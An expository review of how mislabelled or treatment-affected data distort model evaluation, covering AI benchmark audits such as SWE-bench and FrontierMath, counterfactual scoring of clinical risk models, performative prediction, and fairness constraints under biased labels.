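| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
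| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Every model gained 8 to 12 points on the full set, and the ranking stayed the same, but on the revised questions alone GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. The faults affected some models more than others. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 on the full set fell from 7.1 points to 4.9, whereas correcting purely random errors should have widened it.

Other faults came closer to lowering all scores by the same amount. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a statistical model to predict how language models would score on translated questions if the translations had no errors. The predicted scores were higher, but the models' order hardly changed. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested ten models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Leaving out the badly written questions moved models by up to two places, which could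 still change which of two similar models someone chooses.

In one case, the models' ranking largely did not hold. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the examples checked from BIRD and 62.8% of those from Spider 2.0-Snow, two benchmarks that test whether a program can turn an English question into a database query. One question asked about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query used a column that also counted kindergarten.

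The team corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD examples and rescored 16 systems on them. Some systems moved by as many as nine places, and one rose from seventh to first as its score went from 62% to 81%. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was only 0.32, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. A sample of 100 is small, so the new order is also uncertain. But some systems scored lower after the corrections, so they must have matched reference answers that the experts then replaced. Researchers use these public examples to check their systems during development, which may be how the systems picked up the errors.

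Comparing an answer with the key can also go wrong. In many mathematics benchmarks, another language model judges whether the two are equivalent. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had two such judges grade five models on 4,181 competition problems. Gemini 3 Pro came first with one judge but not with the other. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge, which came with the original dataset, scored one model 12 points lower than the newer judge did and another almost 4 points higher. Mathematicians then examined 100 of the judges' disagreements over GPT-5's answers. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of those where the problem itself was not faulty. In one case it rejected a correct fraction because the reference answer was simplified differently.

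### Two programming benchmarks that OpenAI abandoned

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems based on real bug reports. A model sees the report and the code, and its solution counts as correct if it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the problem description.

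That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A programmer working only from the descriptions might therefore have been unable to score much above 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

The faults did not affect all models equally, because the problems come from public code and some of them were in the models' training data. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the name that the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, it recalled the software's release notes, which mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description omitted. This is a real example of the model that copies its labellers' mistakes, because memorized details earned GPT-5.2 points that a model better at programming would have missed without them.

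OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit found that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete work could pass. In others, the model presumably guessed or remembered a detail missing from the description.

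### When models are more accurate than their labels

Label errors matter more as models improve. When a model and a label disagree, either the label is wrong and the model right, or the model is wrong and the label right. If the model's accuracy is a, the label error rate is e, and the errors are independent, these cases have probabilities ae and (1 − a)(1 − e). For a model that is right 98% of the time, tested on labels of which 5% are wrong, the probabilities are 4.9% and 1.9%, so the label is wrong in 4.9 / 6.8, or about 72%, of the disagreements.

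| True accuracy | Measured accuracy with 5% wrong labels | Share of disagreements in which the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.0% | 17% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 98% | 93.2% | 72% |
| 99.5% | 94.6% | 91% |

The share of mismatches in which the label is wrong reaches half when the model is exactly as accurate as the labels. If the model is more accurate than the labels, a developer who counts every mismatch as the model's mistake is wrong about most of them. Progress also becomes hard to see. Halving the model's error rate from 2% to 1% raises its score only from 93.2% to 94.1%.

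A worse model can outscore a better one by repeating some of the wrong labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. A model that repeats three fifths of those wrong labels and makes no other mistakes scores 98%, although it is right only 97% of the time.

Developers often retire a benchmark once models score 90 to 95% on it, assuming that the remaining failures come mostly from bad labels. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this on samples from fifteen older benchmarks. For most of them, faulty questions or answers did account for more than half of the models' failures, but the rest were the models' own mistakes. One simple question described someone stirring coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asked what "it" referred to. Most of the models they tested in early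 2025 did not choose the coffee.

To find faulty questions, Vendrow and colleagues inspected those that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They acknowledge that this method would miss any faulty question on which every model's answer matched the key. Such an error would not change the ranking of those models, but a later model that answered the question correctly would be marked wrong.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows how badly people can underestimate the number of errors in a test. When Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* in October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be safe. On that basis, it classed about 20% of the problems as likely to be out of reach for models at the time. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its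 *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The revised set has 338 problems. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models ranked similarly after the revision, but all of them scored higher, and the best reached 87% on the main set. Some problems that had seemed too hard for models in 2025 were probably just faulty.

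Better models therefore make wrong labels more damaging but easier to find. Using models to find wrong labels works best when people check what the models flag, as Epoch AI did. If developers changed the answer key to whatever the leading models agreed on, any mistake those models share would be scored as correct.

### Labels for the wrong variable

The theory and the audits support using noisy labels to compare models when the errors don't favour one of them. Match rates can then be far from the models' true accuracy and still be higher for the better model. Corrections to Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath changed scores substantially but left the rankings much the same. But a ranking isn't enough for a hospital deciding whether to use a detector at all.

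This evidence also does not help when the label measures the wrong variable. In the pneumonia data, a model that rates patients with asthma as low-risk matches the hospital records better than a model that doctors have corrected. The corrected model is better for deciding who can safely go home, but it matches the records less well on the patients about whom the two models disagree. This violates Dorner and Hardt's assumption, even though every record is correct about what happened in hospital.

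## Scoring predictions when treatment has changed the outcomes

Nobody can observe how a patient who went to intensive care would have fared on an ordinary ward, but if similar patients stayed on the ward, their outcomes provide some evidence. Statisticians use this evidence to score models against the kind of counterfactual target that Tal thinks decision makers usually have in mind. The method depends on assumptions that nobody can fully confirm from the records, and van Geloven and colleagues noted in 2024 that prediction researchers seldom use such techniques.

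### The target and the estimate

Let A be the treatment a patient received, Y what happened, and Yᵃ what would have happened under treatment a. Below, Y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. The records show Yᵃ only for patients who actually got treatment a. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, define the error of a model f under that treatment as

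ψ(a) = E[(Yᵃ − f(X\*))²],

where X\* is the information the model uses. This is the estimand, the exact quantity that someone wants to estimate. For predicted probabilities it is a Brier score, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so lower is better. An ordinary test puts Y in place of Yᵃ and therefore scores the model on whatever mix of treatments the patients received.

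Inverse probability weighting estimates ψ(a) from the patients who did get treatment a. If one in ten patients of some kind got it, each of those counts as ten. In general, a patient counts as 1/e(X), where e(X) is the probability that a patient with characteristics X receives treatment a:

ψ̂(a) = (1/n) Σ [1(Aᵢ = a) / e(Xᵢ)] (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ\*))².

The term 1(Aᵢ = a) is 1 for patients who got treatment a and 0 for everyone else. X must include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome, so the evaluator may need more information than the model uses. The formula will estimate the model's error even if the model is badly wrong.

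### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 pneumonia patients. All the figures are invented.

| | In intensive care | Died there | On the ward | Died there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 900 | 45 (5%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Without asthma | 100 | 4 (4%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |

Altogether, 65 of the 1,000 patients with asthma died, as did 94 of the 1,000 without it. One model, the records model, predicts these rates, 6.5% and 9.4%. A second, the ward model, predicts the risks under ordinary care, which are 20% with asthma and 10% without it.

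To score both models on ordinary care, the evaluator counts each ward patient with asthma as 1/0.1 = 10 patients, so 20 deaths become 200 in 1,000. Each ward patient without asthma counts as 1/0.9 = 1.11 patients, so 90 deaths become 100 in 1,000. If a share r of a group dies and a model predicts p for everyone in it, the group's Brier score is r(1 − r) + (p − r)². Only the second term, the penalty for predicting the wrong risk, can differ between models.

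| | Records model | Ward model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, with asthma | 0.061 | 0.079 |
| Labels, without asthma | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| **Labels, all patients** | **0.073** | **0.082** |
| Ordinary care, with asthma | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Ordinary care, without asthma | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| **Ordinary care, all patients** | **0.134** | **0.125** |

The records model does better than the ward model on the labels but worse on the target. Their AUC ranking also reverses, from 0.55 for the records model and 0.45 for the ward model on the labels to 0.40 and 0.60 under ordinary care.

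The weights matter as well as the choice of patients. Without weights, the models score 0.099 and 0.097 on the 1,000 ward patients. They are in the right order, but the gap is only a fifth of what it should be, because a tenth of the ward patients have asthma, compared with half of all patients.

Weighting also makes the comparison less precise. It depends almost entirely on 100 ward patients with asthma, and the ward model's lead is about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance. When the models are scored against the labels, the records model leads by the same amount, but that lead is nearly nine standard errors, so the hospital would have much stronger statistical evidence for the wrong model.

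### Three assumptions and how they fail

The calculation above is correct only under three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** if a patient received treatment a, the recorded outcome is Yᵃ. "Ordinary care" must therefore mean the same thing in the records and in the question.
- **No unmeasured confounding:** among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who got treatment a would have fared no differently under it from those who didn't.
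- **Positivity:** every kind of patient had some chance of getting treatment a.

Positivity is the easiest assumption to check. Suppose the hospital had sent all 1,000 patients with asthma to intensive care. There would be no ward patients with asthma to weight, and the two models score almost the same on patients without asthma. The ward model is better if patients with asthma would die on the ward at a rate above about 13%, halfway between the two predictions, but we couldn't tell from the records whether they would. The original pneumonia project had this problem with treatment at home, because all its patients were in hospital.

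Fixed rules for deciding who gets treated often cause the same problem. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that offer extra help after discharge to every patient who scores above 10 on a risk index called LACE. Weighting can't show how patients above the cut-off would do without the extra help, because all of them get it.

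Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened without a treatment by taking its effect from outside sources such as clinical trials. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) discusses this method. If a trial had found that intensive care cuts the death rate among patients with asthma to a quarter of the rate on the ward, a death rate of 5% in intensive care would imply 20% on the ward. This assumes that the trial's result applies to this hospital's patients.

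Unmeasured confounding is harder to notice. Suppose doctors kept only the 100 mildest asthma cases on the ward, and 6 of them died. If all 1,000 patients with asthma had stayed there, 200 would have died. If the records don't include severity, the evaluator will weight the 6 deaths up to 60 and conclude that the ward risk for patients with asthma is 6%. The records model will score 0.073 and the ward model 0.083, almost the same as on the labels. The true scores are 0.134 and 0.125, so the evaluator will pick the wrong model.

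Recording severity would help only if some of the severely ill patients had stayed on the ward. If none had, the evaluator would at least know that positivity had failed.

Consistency can fail if a change in policy changes the treatment itself. If the hospital closed its intensive care unit, the wards would have twice as many patients and perhaps no more nurses, so the 20% risk might be too low. Boyer and colleagues also warn that a treatment may have hidden versions, which they think is especially likely in electronic health records, where treatment data are collected passively.

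Nobody can prove that confounding is absent, but evaluators can check how large an error in the estimated treatment effect would change the result. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) proposes repeating the validation with treatment effects that are, for instance, 10% or 20% larger or smaller. In the worked example, ward care adds 15 percentage points to the risk for patients with asthma. If the effect were 20% smaller, their ward risk would be 17%, and the ward model would still score better than the records model. The two models would score equally if the effect were about 45% smaller, but this check can't show whether the estimate is that far off.

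### Tests in which the answer is known

Researchers can test these methods on simulated data, where they know every Yᵃ. Boyer and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, about half of whom started treatment, and fitted one model to the outcomes that occurred and another to the outcomes expected without treatment. Over 10,000 repetitions, the ordinary test gave average errors of 2.9 for the first model and 5.5 for the second. The true errors without treatment were 3.6 and 1.0, and weighting recovered both.

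Weighting works in that simulation because the evaluators modelled the choice of treatment correctly. Another approach uses untreated people to estimate how large the prediction model's error is for each kind of person, then averages those estimates over everyone. A "doubly robust" estimate combines the two approaches and, with enough data, is correct if either the treatment model or the error model is correct. In a second simulation, the true AUC without treatment was 0.784 and the ordinary test gave 0.742. With a wrong model of who gets treated, weighting gave 0.762 and the doubly robust estimate gave 0.782. None of these methods helps if the assumptions about the data fail.

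Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, adapted weighting to treatments that patients may start at any time. They stop counting a patient when the patient departs from the treatment plan in question, and give more weight to similar patients who stay on it. In simulations where they deliberately violated the method's assumptions, its estimates were biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were less biased than those from the common shortcut of scoring only the people who followed the plan.

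Real data rarely show a patient's outcomes under both treatment options, but Chen and colleagues found an exception in urinary tract infections. Laboratories test each patient's bacteria against several antibiotics, so the records show whether an infection would resist a drug the patient never took. The researchers turned 15,806 such records into a mock trial by randomly choosing one of two drugs for each patient and hiding the result for the other. They then ranked 31 models. Pooling scores from both groups, as if the choice of drug made no difference, gave a worse ranking than using the control group alone. Reweighting the treated group to resemble the control group gave a better one, at least in samples of up to 1,000 patients. This is convincing evidence about how to combine two randomised groups, but because the drugs were assigned at random, it doesn't show whether evaluators can correct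 for doctors' choices.

### Results from child protection and hospitals

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019), the earliest of these studies to use a large real dataset, draws on more than 30,000 calls to a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and a model can help by estimating how likely the child is to be reported again within six months if nobody investigates. An investigation may itself change whether the child is reported again.

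The researchers trained one model on all the calls and another to predict what happens without an investigation. The first model did better against the recorded outcomes. On calls that staff had not investigated, the two looked equally good, and the second did better on a doubly robust estimate for all calls. That estimate partly fills in missing outcomes with the second model's own predictions, which might make that model look better than it is if the estimated chances of investigation are wrong.

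Since they couldn't observe the true outcomes, Coston and colleagues also checked the models against social workers' later decisions to place children outside the home. If each model had selected half of the calls for investigation, the first would have missed nearly 50% of the cases that led to placement, and the second would have missed 27%. This supports the second model, although a placement is also a human decision, not a direct measure of danger.

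Coston and colleagues use a hypothetical school to show that the choice of outcome also matters for fairness. Teachers use a model to predict who will fail an exam, and offer tutoring. Only boys attend, because the tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, and everyone who attends passes. Even if the model perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring, comparing its predictions with the actual exam results shows more "false alarms" among boys than among girls, because boys it correctly flagged were tutored and passed.

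The medical applications are less dramatic. Boyer and colleagues compared how well two models predicted the risk of heart disease and stroke without statins, using data on 4,149 Americans, some of whom started taking statins during the study. On the recorded outcomes, the ordinary model had an error of 0.069 and the model designed for statin-free risk had an error of 0.072. The doubly robust estimates reversed the order, with 0.090 for the ordinary model and 0.087 for the other. The worked example shows a similar reversal, but here the gap of 0.003 is half the standard error of either estimate. The three estimation methods also gave the ordinary model errors from 0.086 to 0.109, and Boyer and colleagues conclude that at least one of the models underlying these estimates was probably wrong.

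Keogh and van Geloven applied their method to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant. Their models predicted the risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The predictions put pairs of patients in the right order 74.9% of the time without a transplant and 56.1% of the time with one. Guessing would give 50%. Someone allocating a liver could therefore get useful information about who is in most danger without it, but very little about who would do best with it.

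Chen and colleagues compared LACE with a newer model from the software company Epic, using data from a real trial at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital. The trial randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive follow-up phone calls or not. A trial would need over 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of confirming that Epic's model was better if both models were scored on the control group alone. With the researchers' reweighting method, it would need only about 200. Needing fewer patients doesn't prove that a method is sound, since simply pooling the two groups, which is biased, would also need only about 500.

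Correcting for treatment made little difference in the most recent application. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* (Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts whether prostate cancer will spread within five years. Of the 710 patients in Turin, 302 had their prostate removed soon after diagnosis. The researchers estimated how risk depended on the patients' characteristics and the operation, and then simulated 7,090 patients who did not have the operation. The existing model had an AUC of 0.82 on the actual patients and 0.83 on the simulated ones. A version refitted to the simulated patients reached 0.84.

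That suggests ordinary scores can be nearly right when treatment has only a modest effect on the outcome. However, the operation was also linked to a 61% lower rate of death from *other* causes, which removing the prostate is unlikely to produce. Surgeons probably chose men who were healthier in ways that the data on age, illness and deprivation didn't capture. Zugna and colleagues acknowledge this, and such an implausible effect is one of the few visible signs of unmeasured confounding. The simulated outcomes also follow patterns estimated from the same patients, so the model's good score on them is partly a result of how they were generated.

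### Choosing the right risk

All these methods start by choosing a target, and that choice can matter more than the statistics. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) used data on 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients, 749 of whom received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, they calculated several ten-year risks that someone could reasonably call the patient's prognosis.

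| Event within ten years | Probability | A suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Death, if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% | Deciding about transplants |
| Death, with transplants as available at the time | 43% | Telling the patient what to expect |
| Death before a transplant | 34% | Judging the dangers of the waiting list |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% | Planning dialysis services |

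Only the first of these requires the causal assumptions. The other three describe what happened under existing practice and carry over to new patients only if that practice stays much the same. In a review of 16 models that predicted death on dialysis, the developers of five had implicitly aimed at the first risk without explaining what that meant. Another five were published without any mention of how transplants had been handled, so nobody could tell which risk those models predicted.

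In the invented hospital, a manager planning rehabilitation beds for next year's survivors should use the records model. If the hospital treats a similar group of 2,000 patients in the same way, it can expect 159 deaths and 1,841 survivors. The ward model predicts 300 deaths and 1,700 survivors, so a manager who used it would plan for 141 too few survivors. Adjusting the labels for treatment would make the evaluation worse for this purpose.

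Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend ordinary prediction more broadly, in reply to an article which held that non-causal models may be futile or even harmful. They argue that a clinical prediction model aims to estimate a person's probability of an outcome, not to establish what would happen if someone changed a risk factor. This is right about the manager's forecast, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to treat.

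Some decisions require predicting outcomes under less treatment than patients now receive, but more than none. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) gives the example of a patient's five-year risk of death if heart transplants became much scarcer. In the invented hospital, if intensive care had room for only half of the patients with asthma, chosen at random, the death rate among all patients with asthma would be 12.5%, halfway between 5% and 20%, but neither model predicts this rate.

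### Predictions that change what they predict

The manager's forecast is safe as long as nobody uses it to decide who gets which treatment. When doctors act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes that developers will later use to test it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalised this in 2020 as performative prediction. If D(f) is the distribution of cases that using model f produces, the model's performative risk is its expected error on D(f) rather than on the old data. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged.

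Suppose the hypothetical hospital has 1,000 places in intensive care and gives them all to the group with the higher predicted risk. The hospital starts with the records model and retrains it each year on the latest outcomes. Assume the effects of care stay the same.

| Year | Predicted risk (asthma / no asthma) | Who gets intensive care | Actual death rates | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% / 9.4% | Patients without asthma | 20% / 4% | 240 |
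| 2 | 20% / 4% | Patients with asthma | 5% / 10% | 150 |
| 3 | 5% / 10% | Patients without asthma | 20% / 4% | 240 |

The cycle never ends, and every other year the hospital has 81 more deaths than the 159 it had before it used a model. The ward model would send patients with asthma to intensive care every year, and the hospital would have 150 deaths a year. But the model would keep predicting a 20% risk of death for these patients when only 5% of them died. A developer who retrained it to correct this apparent error would start the cycle again.

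A model can also be stable and still do harm. Suppose a hospital gives intensive care to the group with the *lower* predicted risk because it thinks treating the sickest patients is futile. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for the others is then stable, because the patients with asthma get intensive care and both predictions come true. A model that predicts 20% for patients with asthma and 4% for the others is also stable, because the others get intensive care and both predictions again come true. Both models are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the predicted risks equal the actual death rates, but 150 patients die with the first model and 240 with the second.

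*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves the stronger result that a model can meet a demanding standard of calibration on the outcomes it helps to produce and still have the highest possible performative risk. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to treating the search for a stable model as the solution, and argues that institutions should keep examining what their models do. The hospital example gives this some support, since stability doesn't measure the number of deaths and someone has to check it.

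How much a prediction changes outcomes depends on whether anyone acts on it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

### Harmful models that still score well

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a hospital can retest a harmful model once doctors are using it and still not detect the harm. In the paper's hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour grows, and treats only the patients it expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing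 tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

To see what happens to the score, suppose there are 1,000 patients with each kind of tumour and the centre used to treat them all.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumour | 600 | 600 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumour | 400 | 200 |
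| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy costs 200 patients their lives within six months, and the model's AUC goes up because the two groups now differ more.

A helpful model can lose accuracy for the same reason. Suppose doctors start giving an effective preventive drug to the people a model rates as most likely to have a heart attack. Fewer of those people then have heart attacks, and the model's AUC falls. A developer who watched only the AUC might withdraw the model.

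The proofs cover a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds a single yes-or-no characteristic. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models with good scores in numerical experiments that did not assume extreme treatment effects. They show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for decisions, because using it has not changed the outcomes. The two stable models in the invented hospital are calibrated only after doctors start using them, since neither matches the original death rates of 6.5% and 9.4%.

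Self-fulfilling predictions can also remove the evidence that would expose them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the model puts stem-cell transplant recipients in that group, their survival may get worse because they no longer receive ECMO. If the treatment meanwhile improved enough to save many of them, nobody would notice, and weighting couldn't reveal it, because the new records would contain no such patients who had received ECMO.

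## Whether matching labels less closely can make a model more accurate

Researchers who train models to treat groups of people equally usually report that accuracy falls. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026), for example, a new method brought the gap between groups close to zero but was about 1% less accurate than the best alternatives. A loss is to be expected because a fairness constraint rules out some models, such as those that accept qualified men more often than qualified women, and the best of the remaining models can't score higher than the best of all of them.

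But the score in this argument measures how closely a model matches the labels. If the labels are biased, the model with the highest score may not be the most accurate, and ruling it out may lead to a more accurate model.

Cooper and Abrams make this point about lending. American lenders long refused loans to qualified Black applicants, and the resulting records mark people who would have repaid as likely defaulters. If a model approves such a person, the approval is scored as a mistake. Cooper and Abrams conclude that misclassification is sometimes "the correct thing to do", and that measuring a trade-off between fairness and accuracy on such labels only weighs fairness against past unfairness. They also object to the phrase "cost of fairness". Researchers could just as well speak of the cost of accuracy but rarely do, so fairness is always what has to be justified.

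Tal makes a stronger claim that applies even when every label is correct. In the pneumonia case, no record was wrong, but the model gave patients with asthma low priority because intensive care had saved them. Tal argues that correcting this makes the model more accurate, because its predictions move closer to the risk patients would face without special treatment, and fairer, because care goes to the people who need it. Someone making a fair decision wants a prediction that leaves out the effect of earlier unequal treatment, whether that treatment was unjust or good medicine.

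### An example with biased reviewers

Suppose a company has two groups of 100 job applicants, and 50 people in each group are qualified. Reviewers label the first group correctly. In the second group, they label 30 of the qualified people as unqualified, and nothing in the applications distinguishes those 30 from the other 20 qualified people. The second group then has 20 people labeled qualified and 80 labeled unqualified.

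For the second group, a model that rejects everyone matches 80 of the 100 labels and classifies 50 people correctly. A perfect classifier classifies all 100 people correctly but matches only 70 labels, because the reviewers mislabeled the other 30 people.

Under a constraint called equal opportunity, the model must accept the same share of the people labelled qualified in each group.

| Model | Labels matched, first group | Labels matched, second group | People judged correctly (of 200) | Equal opportunity |
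|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect in the first group, rejects all of the second | 100 | 80 | 150 | No |
| Perfect in both groups | 100 | 70 | 200 | Yes |
| Rejects everyone | 50 | 80 | 100 | Yes |
| Accepts everyone | 50 | 20 | 100 | Yes |

Without the constraint, the first model matches the most labels, with 180. Under the constraint, a model that rejects everyone in the second group must also reject the qualified people in the first group, so it loses 50 matches. The perfect classifier then matches the most labels, with 170. The constraint lowers the match rate from 90% to 85% and raises the model's accuracy about people from 75% to 100%.

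This doesn't always work. If the second group were more than five times as large as the first, rejecting everyone would match more labels than the perfect classifier would, and the constraint would lead to the wrong model.

A stricter constraint, equalized odds, requires equal opportunity and also an equal rate of false alarms in both groups. This would rule out the perfect classifier, which accepts 30 of the 80 people labelled unqualified in the second group and none in the first.

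The reviewers' mistakes also have to be haphazard. If they had turned down the 30 people because they went to a particular college, a model could learn that pattern. It would match every label in both groups and satisfy equal opportunity exactly, but it would still be wrong about those 30 people.

### When a constraint recovers the best model

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved a general version of this result. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, and let h\* be the best possible classifier given what the data reveal about each person. Blum and Stangl assume that h\* accepts the same share of both groups and is wrong about the same share η of each, with its errors spread at random. The data describe the advantaged group faithfully. In the disadvantaged group, a truly positive example (here, a qualified person) stays in the data with probability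 β₊ and a negative one with probability β₋. Each positive example that stays is then relabelled as negative with probability ν. The theorem requires two inequalities:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

If both inequalities hold and the data are unlimited, h\* has the lowest error on the biased data of all the classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on those data. The first inequality ensures that h\* has lower error than rejecting everyone, and the second ensures that it has lower error than accepting everyone. In the hiring example, r is 0.5, η is 0, both β values are 1 and ν is 0.6, so the left-hand sides are 0.4 and 1. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population, both inequalities hold for any η below a third, as long as some of the group's positive examples are still present and correctly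 labelled.

A developer can use this method without knowing how biased the labels are. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) showed that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. It also extended the result to cases where η varies from person to person, and to other kinds of data on which the best classifier is itself fair and robust.

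The assumption that the groups have equal true rates is much harder to relax. Suppose that h\* is wrong about 10% of each group, but accepts half of the first group and only a fifth of the second. It then accepts 90% of the qualified people in the first group and 69% of those in the second. Equal opportunity would rule it out even if every label were correct, and enforcing the rule would reduce true accuracy. Demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates, can also reduce true accuracy. If 50 of 100 people in one group are qualified and 30 of 100 in the other, any model that accepts equal numbers from each makes at least 20 mistakes. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal rates are not realistic everywhere. Their example of a realistic case is crimes that different groups commit about equally often but are arrested for at very different rates.

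Demographic parity can also fail when both groups have the same true rate of qualified people but some people are missing from the data. If half of each group is qualified, but half of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group are missing, a perfect classifier accepts a third of the people who remain in that group and half of the other group, which violates demographic parity.

A developer could also give some examples more weight. In the hiring example, each of the 20 people labelled qualified could count as four, so that both groups appear to be half qualified. Blum and Stangl show that this works when the data have only missing examples or only wrong labels, but can fail when they have both. For example, a group might have 400 people, 100 of them qualified. If 200 of the unqualified people are missing from the data and reviewers mislabel 50 of the qualified ones, 50 of the remaining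 200 people are labelled qualified. That is a quarter, the true rate, so the developer sees nothing to correct. But half of the people who look qualified are labelled unqualified, so the model matches no more labels by accepting people who look qualified than by rejecting them.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, derive weights for a wider range of fairness criteria. They assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen criterion, and that the people who assigned the labels stayed as close to the truth as their bias allowed. If both assumptions hold, training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on the true labels, though for a slightly different mix of people. A developer can't check these assumptions from the biased labels alone, so one who wants to use weights or constraints to improve accuracy needs some other reason to believe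 that the groups are alike.

### Experiments with two sets of labels

To see whether a fairer model is also more accurate, researchers need biased labels for training and better ones for testing. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, created both by simulation. They started from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in a Florida county, and generated "unbiased" labels that had no statistical connection with the protected attribute, such as race. They then corrupted these labels and trained classifiers on them, enforcing fairness to different degrees. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones.

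This may look circular, since the researchers made the true labels fair and then found that fairness helped. Wick and colleagues reply that the result was not guaranteed, because a classifier that guesses at random is also fair. That is correct, but the experiment shows only that the trade-off can reverse, not how often it does. They acknowledge that enforcing fairness could reduce accuracy if the groups really differ, and leave practitioners to judge whether they do. NeurIPS accepted their paper, *Unlocking Fairness*, for its ideas, but the reviewers found the experiments lacking, according to the 2019 meta-review.

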